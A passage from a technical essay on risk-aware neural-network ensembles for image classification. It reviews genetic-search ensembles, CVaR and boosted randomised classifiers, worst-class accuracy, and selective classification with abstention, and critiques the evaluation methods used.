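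The weights need a different kind of crossover because they are continuous. For parent weights a and b and a random number β, the two children receive

½[(1 + β)a + (1 − β)b] and ½[(1 − β)a + (1 + β)b]

If the parents' weights for "dog" are 0.8 and 0.4 and β is 0.5, the children get 0.7 and 0.5. If β is 1.5, they get 0.9 and 0.3. The average stays at 0.6, but the children's weights fall between the parents' when β is below 1 and outside that range when it is above 1.

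The algorithm then selects which ensembles to keep. Suppose A has an F1 score of 0.85 and a residual risk of 0.9, B has 0.83 and 0.4, and C has 0.84 and 1.1. A is better than C on both goals, so A "dominates" C. A is more accurate than B but has more risk, so neither dominates the other, and together they form the Pareto front. NSGA-II, the selection procedure Alpizar Santana used, keeps the ensembles on the front first, then those that would form the front if the first group were removed, and so on until the next generation is full. If only part of a group fits, it gives priority to ensembles that are far from their neighbours, which preserves a range of trade-offs between accuracy and risk.

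The search produces a set of ensembles, from which a developer can choose how much accuracy to give up for less risk. The thesis reports the ensemble with the lowest residual risk in each set. More generations brought diminishing returns. With 21 concerns and five members per ensemble, the lowest residual risk was about 6.5 after 60 generations, about 5.5 after 100 and 5.475 after 2,500.

Alpizar Santana considered training a small network to combine the members' outputs, but that would have required choosing the members beforehand, whereas the genetic algorithm chooses the members and their weights together. He leaves the small network for future research.

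### CIFAR-10 results on old and new images

In the classifier paper, Alpizar Santana and colleagues report that, on the CIFAR-10 test images, an ensemble of ten networks reduced residual risk from 4.84 to 0.23 and reached an F1 score of 0.8549. The thesis gives the same residual risk and F1 score, but as results "during training of the ensemble". On images that Alpizar Santana had kept out of the search, residual risk was 2.295 and the F1 score was 0.8417. Residual risk therefore fell by 53% on held-out images, compared with the 95% reported in the paper.

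| Risk concerns | Members | Residual risk, search images | Residual risk, held-out images | F1, search images | F1, held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (starting from 4.84) | 2 | 1.015 | 3.61 | 0.821 | 0.810 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.85 | 2.505 | 0.848 | 0.833 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.23 | 2.295 | 0.855 | 0.842 |
| 21 (starting from 18.035) | 2 | 7.02 | 8.44 | 0.792 | 0.786 |
| 21 | 5 | 5.475 | 7.89 | 0.827 | 0.824 |
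| 21 | 10 | 5.13 | 7.67 | 0.842 | 0.838 |

The search probably used the same test images as the individual networks, though the thesis doesn't say so outright. It describes splitting the 10,000 test images in half, one half for testing individual networks and the other for testing the finished ensembles. Each half has about 500 images per class, and the ratings from the search fit that number. For a very common class and a serious error, for example, ratings of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8 correspond to two, three and four errors in 500.

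If so, the same images were used twice, first to determine which networks were on the Pareto front and could enter the pool, and then to guide the search. The search also scored many ensembles on them. In a later experiment, Alpizar Santana used 50 candidate ensembles per generation. At that size, 2,500 generations would mean scoring 125,000 ensembles on the same 5,000 images and reporting the one with the lowest risk, so some of that ensemble's advantage would be luck with those images.

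The effect is clear for the largest concern, dogs classified as cats. The ten-member ensemble's rate of this error, converted from its ratings, was 2.8% on the search images and 5.8% on the held-out images.

Error counts are steadier than residual risk, which ignores any error below the accepted level. Applying the same conversion to all nine concerns gives an average of 219 errors within them per 5,000 images for the ordinary networks. The ten-member ensemble made 93 on the search images and about 120 on the held-out images, reductions of 58% and 45%. The ordinary networks made about 1,025 errors of all kinds. If the ensemble's accuracy was close to its F1 score, as is usual with equally common classes, it made roughly 790. In that case, errors outside the nine concerns fell by only about 17%, a much smaller reduction than for the harmful errors within them.

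These comparisons are with an average network, but a developer could have deployed the best one. In the nine-concern experiment, the individual networks had residual risks from about 2.5 to 8. The lowest was close to the ensemble's held-out score of 2.295, although that network's score would probably also have worsened on new images. The ensemble had an F1 score of 0.842, compared with almost 0.82 for the highest-scoring individual network.

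Small differences in residual risk between the ensembles are weak evidence that one is safer than another. On held-out images, going from five members to ten reduced residual risk by 0.21. For serious errors on a common class, where the risk scale is steepest, two fewer mistakes on 500 images lower it by 0.2. The thesis reports one ensemble for each setting and notes that another run of the search might find a different one, so showing that ten members are reliably safer than five would require repeated runs.

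### Errors that became more common

With 21 concerns, residual risk fell from 18.035 to 7.67 on the held-out images with ten members, but 14 of the 21 concerns remained above the accepted level. Four had higher ratings than before. One of them, car read as aeroplane, rose by about one image. The other three became more common in the ensembles of every size. Converted from their ratings, their error rates on held-out images were:

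| Error | Ordinary networks | 2 members | 5 members | 10 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog read as deer | 3.9% | 7.6% | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| Bird read as dog | 4.8% | 7.6% | 5.8% | 7.0% |
| Horse read as deer | 5.3% | 9.0% | 6.6% | 6.4% |

Alpizar Santana compares this to a mattress, where pushing down some springs makes others come up. The search minimises the total, so one risk can increase if others fall by more. With ten members, misclassification of deer as cats fell from 4.6% to 0.8%, which outweighed the increase in dogs misclassified as deer. Whether that trade-off makes a car safer depends on what the car does after each error.

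In all three errors, the ensemble answers "dog" or "deer" too readily. Ten of the 21 concerns are misread dogs or deer, and specialists trained against those concerns learn to favour these two answers. The side effect seen in the cat and dog specialists may have carried over into the finished ensemble. A list of the chosen members and their weights would show whether it did, but the thesis doesn't give one for the classifiers.

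New concerns could also appear outside the original 21. By definition, residual risk includes every class pair above the accepted level, so any new concern should raise the total. The printed total of 7.67 equals the sum of the excesses for the original 21 concerns, so either no new concern appeared or the calculation left new ones out. A full confusion matrix for the ensemble would show which.

### Traffic signs

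For the German signs, Alpizar Santana used seven speed-limit classes and an eighth class for all other signs. The ordinary networks were already accurate, with an average F1 score of 0.9825. At the lower accepted level, there were 11 concerns, and ensembles of two, five and ten networks reduced residual risk on the final test images from 9.405 to 2.71, 1.475 and 1.1 respectively. The ensemble of ten had an F1 score of 0.9947. At the higher level, there were four concerns, and ten networks reduced residual risk from 3.59 to zero.

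These reductions look much better than those on CIFAR-10, and the gap between search and final test is smaller. With 11 concerns and ten members, residual risk was 0.7 in the search and 1.1 in the final test. But the final test images may not have been new. Alpizar Santana took 100 signs of each class, 800 in all, from the benchmark's test set and shifted and rotated them to create 4,756 images. According to one passage, the individual networks were tested only on the remaining test images, but according to another, they were tested on all 4,756 original test images.

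The ratings support the second description. During the search, the ten-member ensemble had a rating of 1.79 for reading 80 km/h as 50. This corresponds to an error rate of 0.16%, or one error in about 630 images, which matches the 630 signs of 80 km/h in the full test set. If 100 of them had been set aside, one error would have given a rating of 1.94. The final test images therefore seem to be altered copies of signs that the search had already used. They test whether the ensemble tolerates small shifts and rotations, but are much weaker evidence of how well it reads new signs.

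The number of errors behind these ratings is also small. The largest concern, reading 60 km/h as 80, fell from about 12 errors per 450 signs to 4 in the final test. The one concern that ended slightly higher, reading 60 km/h as a sign other than a speed limit, was a single misread sign. One such error exceeds the lower accepted level, so bringing every concern below that level would require a test with no errors of some kinds.

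### Comparisons that would explain the improvement

The thesis chapter on classifiers compares the ensembles with individual networks and with ensembles of other sizes. These comparisons can't separate the effects of ordinary ensembling, the search and the specialists. Three further tests would separate them, and each could use networks that Alpizar Santana had already trained.

Comparing the method with an equal-weight average of ten ordinary networks would show how much of the improvement comes from ensembling alone. If that average had a residual risk near 2.3 and an F1 score near 0.84 on the held-out images, the risk-aware parts of the method would have added nothing measurable. If its residual risk were near 4, most of the reduction would come from the search, the specialists or both.

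Running the same search on ordinary networks only would show whether the specialists are needed. The search can reduce a harmful error without them, because the per-class weights can act like a changed decision threshold. Suppose the members' average probabilities are 0.46 for "cat", 0.42 for "dog" and 0.12 for "deer". If every member has a weight of 0.8 for "cat" and 1 for the other classes, the score for "cat" drops to 0.37 and the ensemble predicts "dog". With these weights, the ensemble will misclassify fewer dogs as cats and more cats as dogs, as the specialists do.

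The members chosen in the object-detection experiments don't settle this. For the main ensemble of four, the search picked three specialists and one ordinary detector. Alpizar Santana takes this as a sign that the search detected the specialists' value, but that experiment's pool had ten specialists and two ordinary detectors, so four random picks would include 3.3 specialists on average.

Applying the least-cost rule to the averaged probabilities of ordinary networks would test whether the method needs either specialists or a genetic search. Developers could start with a cost of 1 for every error, raise the costs of the nine concerns, and keep the values that give the lowest residual risk on the search images. They would fit nine numbers instead of choosing ten members and 100 weights, which would leave less room to overfit those images.

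For a fair test, all three alternatives should have the same number of members and use the same search and held-out images. The results should also show the full trade-off between F1 score and residual risk, since a method can always reduce one harmful error by predicting that wrong label less often. The specialists would be shown to be useful if they repeatedly achieved a lower risk than the other methods at the same F1 score, including on new images.

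### Object detection

In object detection, an ensemble has to match its members' boxes before it can combine their labels. In their paper on object detection, Alpizar Santana and colleagues group boxes that overlap substantially, average their coordinates and add up the weighted class probabilities. For the thesis, Alpizar Santana tested the method on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs of objects from 20 classes. An ensemble of four detectors reduced residual risk from 3.32 to 1.08 on the search images and to 1.79 on held-out images, although the risk of mistaking a bicycle for a person rose from 3.12 to 3.50. The search took 28 hours to run 125 generations. On a desktop computer, one detector took 0.14 seconds per image, four took 0.53 and 16 took 2.07. A car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres in 0.53 seconds, so the method would need faster hardware or software for many driving decisions.

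The thesis gives a different matching procedure from the one in the paper. It takes each true box in the labelled image and finds each detector's best match, so detections that match no real object never reach the ensemble's output. A car on the road has no true boxes and could not filter out false detections this way. If the experiments followed this procedure, the ensemble's detection scores are too favourable. On held-out images, the ordinary detectors averaged 0.431 on mean average precision, the standard measure for both labels and positions, and the ensemble reached 0.537. The procedure may account for some of that increase.

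### Later searches with several goals

Researchers have since applied similar searches to other combinations of goals. *Fairness-aware Multiobjective Evolutionary Learning* (2024) evolves a population of neural networks to reduce their prediction loss and several measures of unfairness. One measure takes the false-positive rates for two groups of people, divides the lower rate by the higher, and subtracts the result from 1. Rates of 4% and 8% give 1 − 4/8 = 0.5, and equal rates give 0.

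Keeping such measures as separate goals avoids a weakness of the York total, in which a large reduction in one risk can outweigh an increase in another. If each concern were a separate goal, an ensemble that misclassified more dogs as deer could not dominate one that misclassified fewer, however well it did on the other goals. But with 21 goals, few ensembles would be at least as good as another on all of them, so the Pareto front would contain most of the population and give the search little guidance. The fairness work uses Two_Arch2, an algorithm intended for many goals, which keeps one archive of solutions close to the best compromises and another of varied solutions.

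Ensemble members can also come directly from a Pareto front. *Multiobjective Evolutionary Pruning of Deep Neural Networks with Transfer Learning* (2023) searches for parts of networks to remove, then builds ensembles from the networks on the resulting front. On one image collection, combining networks with accuracies near 90% gave an ensemble accuracy of almost 96%. The search did not target any particular harmful error, so the gain is another reason to compare the York ensembles with ensembles of ordinary networks.

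A simpler search may also be enough. *Hardware Aware Ensemble Selection for Balancing Predictive Accuracy and Cost* (2024) compares several population-based searches with greedy selection, which builds an ensemble by repeatedly adding the model that helps most. The data are mostly tables rather than images, and the differences are often tiny. On one dataset, a population-based search scored 0.8872 and greedy selection 0.8863, with a spread of about 0.005 between runs. A version of the search that also considered prediction time scored 0.8852. Running greedy selection on the York pool of 80 networks would show whether the 13-hour genetic search for a ten-member ensemble found anything a much simpler method would have missed.

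## Risk as loss on the worst cases

Expected cost and residual risk both depend on which wrong label a classifier gives. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction α of images, depends on how unevenly the losses fall across them. A loss can be an entry from a cost matrix, a cross-entropy value, or simply 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Suppose two classifiers have these losses on ten images:

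| Classifier | Losses | Average | CVaR at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 4, 10 | 1.6 | 7 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.6 | 2 |

The expected cost is the same, but most of A's falls on two images.

A program can find CVaR by sorting the losses and averaging the highest. It can also use a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev, which *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) describes as particularly convenient for training:

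CVaR = minimum over t of [ t + (1/α) × average of max(loss − t, 0) ]

For A, t = 4 gives 4 + 5 × 0.6 = 7, while t = 0 gives 8 and t = 10 gives 10. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) gives another equivalent description, in which an adversary reweights the images to maximize the average loss but can't give any image more than 1/α times its normal weight. At α = 20%, the adversary counts A's two worst images five times each and ignores the other eight.

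Some authors write the average over the worst 5% of cases as CVaR at 0.05 and others as CVaR at 0.95, so "CVaR at 0.05" can mean the average over either the worst 5% or the worst 95%.

### One fixed network, scored right or wrong

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals*, give a common reason for using CVaR. If a minority makes up at least a fraction α of the population, its average loss can't exceed the CVaR at α, even if nobody recorded who belongs to it.

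For a single network scored only as right or wrong, this guarantee says nothing that the error rate doesn't. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, give a short proof. Take n images on which the network makes e errors, and suppose αn is a whole number. If e is at least αn, the worst αn images are all errors and the CVaR is 1. If e is smaller, the worst αn images include all e errors and otherwise only correct answers, so their average loss is e/(αn). Since e/n is the error rate,

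CVaR = min(1, error rate / α)

A network with a 4% error rate has a CVaR of 0.4 on the worst 10% of cases and 1 on the worst 2%. Another fixed network can have a lower CVaR only if it also has a lower error rate. If a network is wrong on 10% of images, the guarantee for a 10% minority is also empty, because it only limits the error rate on that minority to 100%.

The proof requires all errors to have the same loss. If losses differ, ranking classifiers by CVaR can reverse their order by expected loss. Suppose that on 1,000 images one classifier makes two errors with a loss of 50 each, and another makes 120 errors with a loss of 1 each. The first has the lower expected loss, 0.10 compared with 0.12, but the higher CVaR at 1%, 10 compared with 1.

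### Drawing a network at random

Zhai and colleagues get around the result by picking one network from an ensemble at random for each image. The loss on an image is then the probability of picking a network that misclassifies it, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1. They prove that a randomised classifier never has a higher CVaR than a fixed one with the same error rate. Its CVaR is much lower only if the networks fail on different images.

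Their method adapts boosting, an older technique that trains classifiers in sequence and gives more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong:

1. Train one network normally for a few epochs (20 on CIFAR-10), and give all training images equal weight.
2. Train a copy of that network further on batches that sample the images in proportion to their weights.
3. Multiply the weight of every image the new network gets wrong by a constant, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. In the experiments the constant was e, or about 2.7.
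4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are enough networks.
5. On separate selection images, choose the probability of drawing each network so that CVaR at the chosen α is as low as possible.

With the formula above, the last step becomes a linear program, which standard software can solve. A developer who wants a different α has to repeat only this step. A version that sets the image weights by a similar optimisation requires training new networks for each α, and it did almost no better on CIFAR-10.

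If each network's weighted error on the n training images is at most g, the method guarantees that an equal-probability draw from T networks has a CVaR of at most g + √(ln n / 2T), given a suitable constant in step 3. With 50,000 images and 100 networks, the second term is 0.23, and reducing it to 0.1 takes more than 500 networks. The guarantee covers only the training images, and modern networks can often label all of those correctly, in which case even a single network has a CVaR of zero on them.

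The evidence about new images therefore comes from experiments. Zhai and colleagues used COMPAS (tabular records for predicting whether offenders will reoffend), CelebA (photographs of faces, to be classified as blond or not blond), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained 100 networks each for COMPAS and CIFAR-10 and 50 each for the other two, and repeated every experiment five times. At small values of α, the ensemble's CVaR was much lower than that of one ordinary network on all four datasets. At large values, the two were nearly equal because step 5 gave almost all the probability to the first, ordinary network. On both CIFAR datasets, the ensemble's average error was mostly higher than the ordinary network's.

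The improvement slowed after about 30 networks, which together took three to six times as long to train as a single one. Spending that time on one larger network might have improved average accuracy more. *To Boost or not to Boost* (2021) found that one large network is usually more accurate than a boosted ensemble with the same total number of weights.

### A random draw compared with a vote

Imagine three networks that each fail on a different third of the images:

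| Images | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Error probability, random draw | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Wrong | Right | Right | 1/3 | Right |
| Second third | Right | Wrong | Right | 1/3 | Right |
| Last third | Right | Right | Wrong | 1/3 | Right |
| CVaR at 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

Drawing a network at random cuts the CVaR from 1 to 1/3, but a vote removes every error and so cuts it to zero. Zhai and colleagues motivate their method with a similar example, in which five networks are each 90% accurate and at least four of them are right on every image. A random draw lowers the CVaR at 10% from 1 to 0.2 but leaves the accuracy at 90%, whereas a vote would be right every time.

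The result changes if each network is right on a different third of the images and the other two always agree on the same wrong answer. A vote is then wrong on every image, while a network drawn at random is right a third of the time. On any given image, voting does better than a random draw if most of the networks are right, and worse if most of them share the same wrong answer.

Real collections contain both kinds of image. Take the earlier example of 900 easy and 100 hard images, with error rates of 4% and 64%. If the wrong networks agree, three networks trained independently would typically give:

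| Networks that are wrong | Images | Error probability, random draw | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 | 1 | Wrong |
| 2 | 48 | 2/3 | Wrong |
| 1 | 124 | 1/3 | Right |
| 0 | 802 | 0 | Right |

The vote makes 74 errors and the random draw makes about 99, but the CVaR at 10% is 0.74 for the vote and 0.67 for the random draw. The random draw looks safer on this measure because it gives the 48 images on which two networks fail some chance of a correct label, but it also risks errors on 124 images that the vote gets right.

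The choice of α can also determine in advance whether a vote or a random draw scores better. A vote is a fixed classifier, so its CVaR is 1 whenever α is at or below its error rate. The CVaR of a random draw is below 1 unless all the networks fail together on at least a fraction α of the images. At a small enough α, the draw can therefore have a lower CVaR than a vote that makes far fewer mistakes.

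Zhai and colleagues compared their ensemble with one ordinary network and with an equal-probability draw from the boosted networks, but not with a majority vote. Their experiments therefore show that randomising improves on a single network by this measure, but not whether it improves on majority voting, the ordinary way of using an ensemble. Testing that would need no further training.

### Five networks with nearly equal accuracy

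CVaR can tell networks apart when the loss is graded. Liu and colleagues compared five published networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using cross-entropy as the loss. The variances below follow from their figures for the mean plus half the variance:

| Network | Accuracy | Mean loss | Variance of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 1.261 | 7.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 1.283 | 6.2 |
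| ShuffleNet | 69.4% | 1.360 | 10.7 |
| Inception | 69.5% | 1.829 | 25.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 1.247 | 8.2 |

Inception's accuracy is typical of the group, but its loss varies far more than that of the other networks. ResNet-18 has the lowest mean loss, while GoogLeNet is best when variance is taken into account, so the choice of measure can change which network a developer picks.

The CVaR figures in the same comparison need correcting. Liu and colleagues describe them as averages over the worst 5% of losses and report 1.327 for VGG-11 and 1.925 for Inception. Each figure equals the mean loss divided by 0.95, so the figures rank the networks exactly as the mean does and add no information about the tail. Dividing by 0.95 would give the average over the worst 95% of losses if the best 5% had almost no loss. If VGG-11's worst 5% averaged 1.327, no image outside that 5% could have a loss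 above 1.327, and the variance would be below 1 instead of 7.9.

High cross-entropy on the worst cases mainly reflects confidence in wrong answers. Suppose a network's raw score for a wrong class is 10 higher than for the true one, with no other classes in contention. The loss is 10.0. Halving all raw scores, as temperature scaling might, cuts the loss to 5.0 but leaves the most probable class unchanged, so developers who choose that class would see the same errors. The change could matter a great deal under the least-cost rule, because a dangerous class with a probability near zero can't trigger a cautious answer.

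Training directly for a low CVaR can also produce a useless classifier. Liu and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 points of one class and 50 of another, minimising the average loss over the worst 5%. The model gave nearly every point a probability of about 0.5. This kept all the losses near 0.69, so none was very high, but the model barely distinguished the classes.

### The worst-served class

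Worst-class accuracy is a network's lowest recall on any single class. It requires no choice of α and can distinguish networks with almost the same overall accuracy. *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026) tested seven variants of a network on CIFAR-10, and all of them did worst on cats. Overall accuracy ranged only from 90.95% to 91.36%, but accuracy on cats ranged from 74.5% to 80.2%. The variant that did best on cats had the lowest overall accuracy.

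With 1,000 cat images in the test set, each of these figures has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The difference between the best and worst variants is probably real, but the best two differ by only three images, which is well within the error. Worst-class accuracy also doesn't measure which wrong label the network gives. In the York driving scenario, misclassifying a cat as a dog has a very low impact, so improving accuracy on cats might do little for safety.

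Researchers have tried to raise worst-class accuracy through training. *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which some classes had few images. Its method had the highest worst-class accuracy in every setting except one, where even the rare classes had enough images. A widely used alternative, which gives the classes the weights least favourable to the network, did worse than ordinary training in one of the CIFAR-100 settings. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports gains of 8.2% for birds and 9.1% for cats, the two worst classes, when training on a tenth of CIFAR-10. With all the training images, performance was already close to its ceiling.

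*Robust and Fair Multi-Class Classification via Systemic Risk* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2025) uses a milder penalty than the worst case. It takes the average loss and adds κ times the average amount by which losses exceed that average. If three classes have losses of 2, 4 and 12, the average is 6. Only the third loss exceeds it, by 6, so the average excess across the three classes is 2, and κ = 0.5 gives a total of 7. The penalty can apply to the images within each class, to the classes, or to both.

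The experiments tested linear classifiers, not neural networks, on handwritten digits with damaged training data. With few examples and 90% of the pixels missing, the penalty lowered the average test loss for all ten digits. For the first digit, it fell 42%, from 3.99 to 2.33, and the loss with the full penalty included fell by the same proportion. The method therefore helped typical images about as much as the worst ones, perhaps because it reduced overfitting. Too large a penalty did harm. In a test with six digits, the ordinary classifier had a better F1 score than the penalized one when κ was high.

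### Spreading errors without reducing them

Drawing a network at random for each image doesn't lower the total number of errors. The ensemble's error rate is the average of its networks' rates, weighted by how often each is drawn. In the example with three networks, a developer gets about 100 errors on 300 images whether they draw a network for each image or always use the same one. After the draws, each image has either a right or a wrong label, and the worst third of the outcomes are all errors. The CVaR falls only because Zhai and colleagues average over the possible draws before they select the worst images.

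*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) deliberately takes the worst fraction of losses over images and outcomes together, so high losses count equally whether they are spread over many images or recur on one. The paper addresses uncertainty about the true label, but the same calculation applied to the random draw would show no improvement over one fixed network.

People who care most about the worst-served group can answer that how errors are spread across people matters in itself. Suppose a face-recognition door uses one of the three networks, and a third of the staff can never get in. If the door instead picks a network at random for each attempt, everyone fails a third of the time. The expected number of failed attempts is the same, but many people would find the random draw fairer, and failures that fall on the same people every day may do more harm than occasional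 ones. This argument is weaker when a single error can kill, because a random draw then changes who is at risk without reducing the expected number of deaths.

The reply also depends on the networks failing on different groups. *GF-Score* (2026), which measures how well networks withstand deliberate disturbances, found that cats were the least robust class in 13 of 17 CIFAR-10 models. When networks share a worst class, drawing one at random can do little to even out the losses between classes. Drawing equally from the seven variants above would give 78.3% accuracy on cats, compared with 80.2% from always using the variant that was best on cats.

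Zhai and colleagues acknowledge other problems. Someone whose credit-card application fails could resubmit it until the draw picks a network that approves it. Boosting also puts heavy weight on mislabelled images, because a good network's correct answers on them keep counting as errors. After ten such errors, an image has about 22,000 times the weight of one that every network got right. They suggest ignoring the images with the highest losses during training, although that could also exclude rare cases that matter.

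Their ensembles improved results in the tail by lowering accuracy for the majority group, a trade-off they call inevitable if average accuracy doesn't rise. Voting can raise average accuracy, though it may benefit some groups more than others. Penalties in training can also help a disadvantaged group without a lottery. Using survey data about drug use, Dentcheva and Tian compared how often their classifier and an ordinary one correctly identified drug users of each gender. With their classifier, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher rose from 0.79 to 0.90, while the F1 score fell only from 0.815 to 0.810.

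## Declining to answer when the ensemble is unsure

A vote, an average and a random draw all give every image a label. A classifier can instead abstain when it is unsure. This prevents errors without making the networks better at recognising images, but a person, another sensor or a slower program must then handle the unlabelled images.

### Chow's rule

The least-cost rule can treat abstention as one more possible answer. Let d be the cost of abstaining, on the same scale as the costs of errors. For a single image, answering k has the expected cost R(k) defined earlier, while abstaining costs d whatever the true class is. The cheapest policy is therefore to

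abstain when minₖ R(k) > d

and otherwise to give the label with the smallest R(k). The average cost over all images is lowest when the expected cost of each one is, so no other policy does better with the same probabilities, provided they are accurate. The rule bears the name of C. K. Chow, who studied rejection in character recognition in 1957 and analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970.

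If every error has a loss of 1, R(k) is 1 − pₖ, and the classifier abstains when its highest probability is below 1 − d. With d = 0.2, it answers only when that probability is at least 0.8.

When errors have unequal costs, the highest probability alone is not enough to decide whether to abstain. Suppose abstaining costs 1. Under the speed-sign costs used earlier, the sign with probabilities of 0.705 for "30", 0.260 for "20" and 0.035 for "130" had a smallest expected cost of 1.06, for the answer "20", so the classifier should abstain. For a sign with probabilities of 0.70 for "30" and 0.30 for "20", answering "20" has an expected cost of only 0.70, so the classifier should answer, even though its highest probability is slightly lower. The first sign has a higher expected cost because of the small chance that it is a 130 sign.

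Suppose the car's loss is 100 for missing a pedestrian, 1 for braking needlessly and 0.5 for running a slower second check. If the probability of a pedestrian is p, answering "background" has an expected loss of 100p, which is less than 0.5 when p is below 0.005. Answering "pedestrian" has an expected loss of 1 − p, which is less than 0.5 when p is above 0.5. The car should run the second check when p is between these two values. If the check had a loss of 1, it would never be worthwhile, because braking has an expected loss of at most 1.

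In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) argue that meaningful penalties are often hard to specify, such as the penalty for an autopilot disengaging. They instead fix a tolerable error rate and classify as many images as possible without exceeding it. The developer doesn't have to state a penalty for abstaining, but the method still implies one. If all errors are equally bad, a developer who accepts only predictions with confidence above 0.8 is in effect treating an abstention as one fifth as bad as an error.

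### Drawing the risk-coverage curve

A developer who has no value for d can look at every threshold at once. The table ranks ten invented predictions by their highest probability and shows what happens as the classifier answers more of them:

| Images answered | Probability of the last one | Last one correct? | Coverage | Selective risk | Errors per image received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Yes | 10% | 0% | 0% |
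| 2 | 0.98 | Yes | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.97 | Yes | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.95 | No | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.91 | Yes | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.86 | Yes | 60% | 16.7% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.80 | Yes | 70% | 14.3% | 10% |
| 8 | 0.71 | No | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 9 | 0.62 | Yes | 90% | 22.2% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.48 | No | 100% | 30% | 30% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. It jumps at each error and falls with each correct answer. A perfect ranking would put the three errors last, keeping the risk at zero up to 70% coverage.

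Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which here is the average of the selective-risk column, 0.153. A perfect ranking would score 0.065. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that this area gives too much weight to errors at the top of the ranking. Suppose two classifiers each rank ten answers, with X's errors at ranks 1 and 10 and Y's at ranks 4 and 6. Of the 16 ways to pair an error with a correct answer, X ranks the correct answer higher in eight and Y in seven, so X's ranking is slightly better. Yet X's area is worse, at 0.303 compared with 0.174 for Y. X's first error makes its selective risk 100% at 10% coverage and 50% at 20% coverage, and these high values dominate the average.

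Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalised risk (the last column of the table), which divides the errors by all the images received rather than only those answered. The area under its curve is the average risk of an undetected failure, which is 0.11 for X and 0.12 for Y. Moving an error up one rank always adds the same amount to this area, whereas under the older measure a move from rank 2 to rank 1 adds nine times as much as one from rank 10 to rank 9. In a benchmark of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, the new measure substantially changed the ranking of the methods on five datasets.

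The generalised measure already counts a confident error at every threshold that lets it through, so the danger of such errors is not a strong reason to prefer the older measure. The older measure's extra penalty comes from dividing by very few answers, at coverages where hardly anybody would run a classifier. If the coverage is already fixed, selective risk at that coverage is the right figure to report, as Traub and colleagues accept.

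Both kinds of risk can be computed with a cost matrix instead of by counting errors. For a risk-aware ensemble, using a cost matrix matters more than the choice of area, because abstention can remove most errors while preventing little harm. In the earlier example with 1,000 speed signs, abstaining on a tenth of them cut the error rate by more than half but hardly lowered the expected cost per answer.

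### Signals from several networks

An ensemble offers more than one way to rank its answers. The table compares four of them on three invented images, each seen by three members:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' probabilities for "dog" | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.95, 0.80, 0.05 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 |
| Remaining probability | All on "cat" | All on "cat" | Half on "cat", half on "deer" |
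| Highest averaged probability | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Disagreement | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| All members choose "dog"? | Yes | No | Yes |

Entropy is −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Disagreement is the entropy of the members' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions, so it is zero when all members give the same probabilities.

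If the averaged probabilities are accurate and all errors are equally bad, Chow's rule treats the three images alike, because "dog" is wrong with probability 0.4 in each case. The other signals can help only if that probability is inaccurate, for example on unfamiliar images. Results from Abe and colleagues suggest that disagreement adds little there.

Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the highest class probability with an approximation of ensemble disagreement that needs only one network. They ran the network many times, each time switching off a random part of it, and measured how much the probability of the top class varied. The two signals performed almost identically on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, when the network answered 60% of the images, its error rate on those images was 10% using the highest probability and more than 20% using the variation.

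Unanimity is the easiest signal to explain to a user, but it doesn't account for how confident each member is, so image 1 passes. With three members, an agreement rule also has only two useful settings (two must agree, or all three), whereas a probability threshold can produce almost any coverage.

### Entropy against a combination of signals

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tested whether combining several signals into one score is an improvement, using a single ResNet-18 trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. The network misclassified 708 of the 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 92.92%. Gogulapati compared three signals: the highest probability, the entropy, and the distance from the network's internal representation of an image to the average for correctly classified images of the predicted class. Logistic regression, fitted on 1,000 separate images, combined either the first two signals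 or all three into an estimated probability of error.

The table gives the number of errors among the answered images:

| Score | 50% coverage | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 8 | 43 | 98 | 283 |
| Entropy | 8 | 43 | 98 | 281 |
| Distance | 48 | 157 | 269 | 461 |
| Highest probability and entropy | 8 | 43 | 99 | 282 |
| All three | 34 | 111 | 171 | 286 |

Plain entropy clearly beat the combination of three signals, but only tied with using the highest probability and with the combination of two. Adding the distance hurt most among the most confident half of the predictions, where it let through more than four times as many errors. Gogulapati suggests that the confidence scores there are so close together that noise in the distance reorders them, but did not test this. The distance measure was also simple, so a better one might help more.

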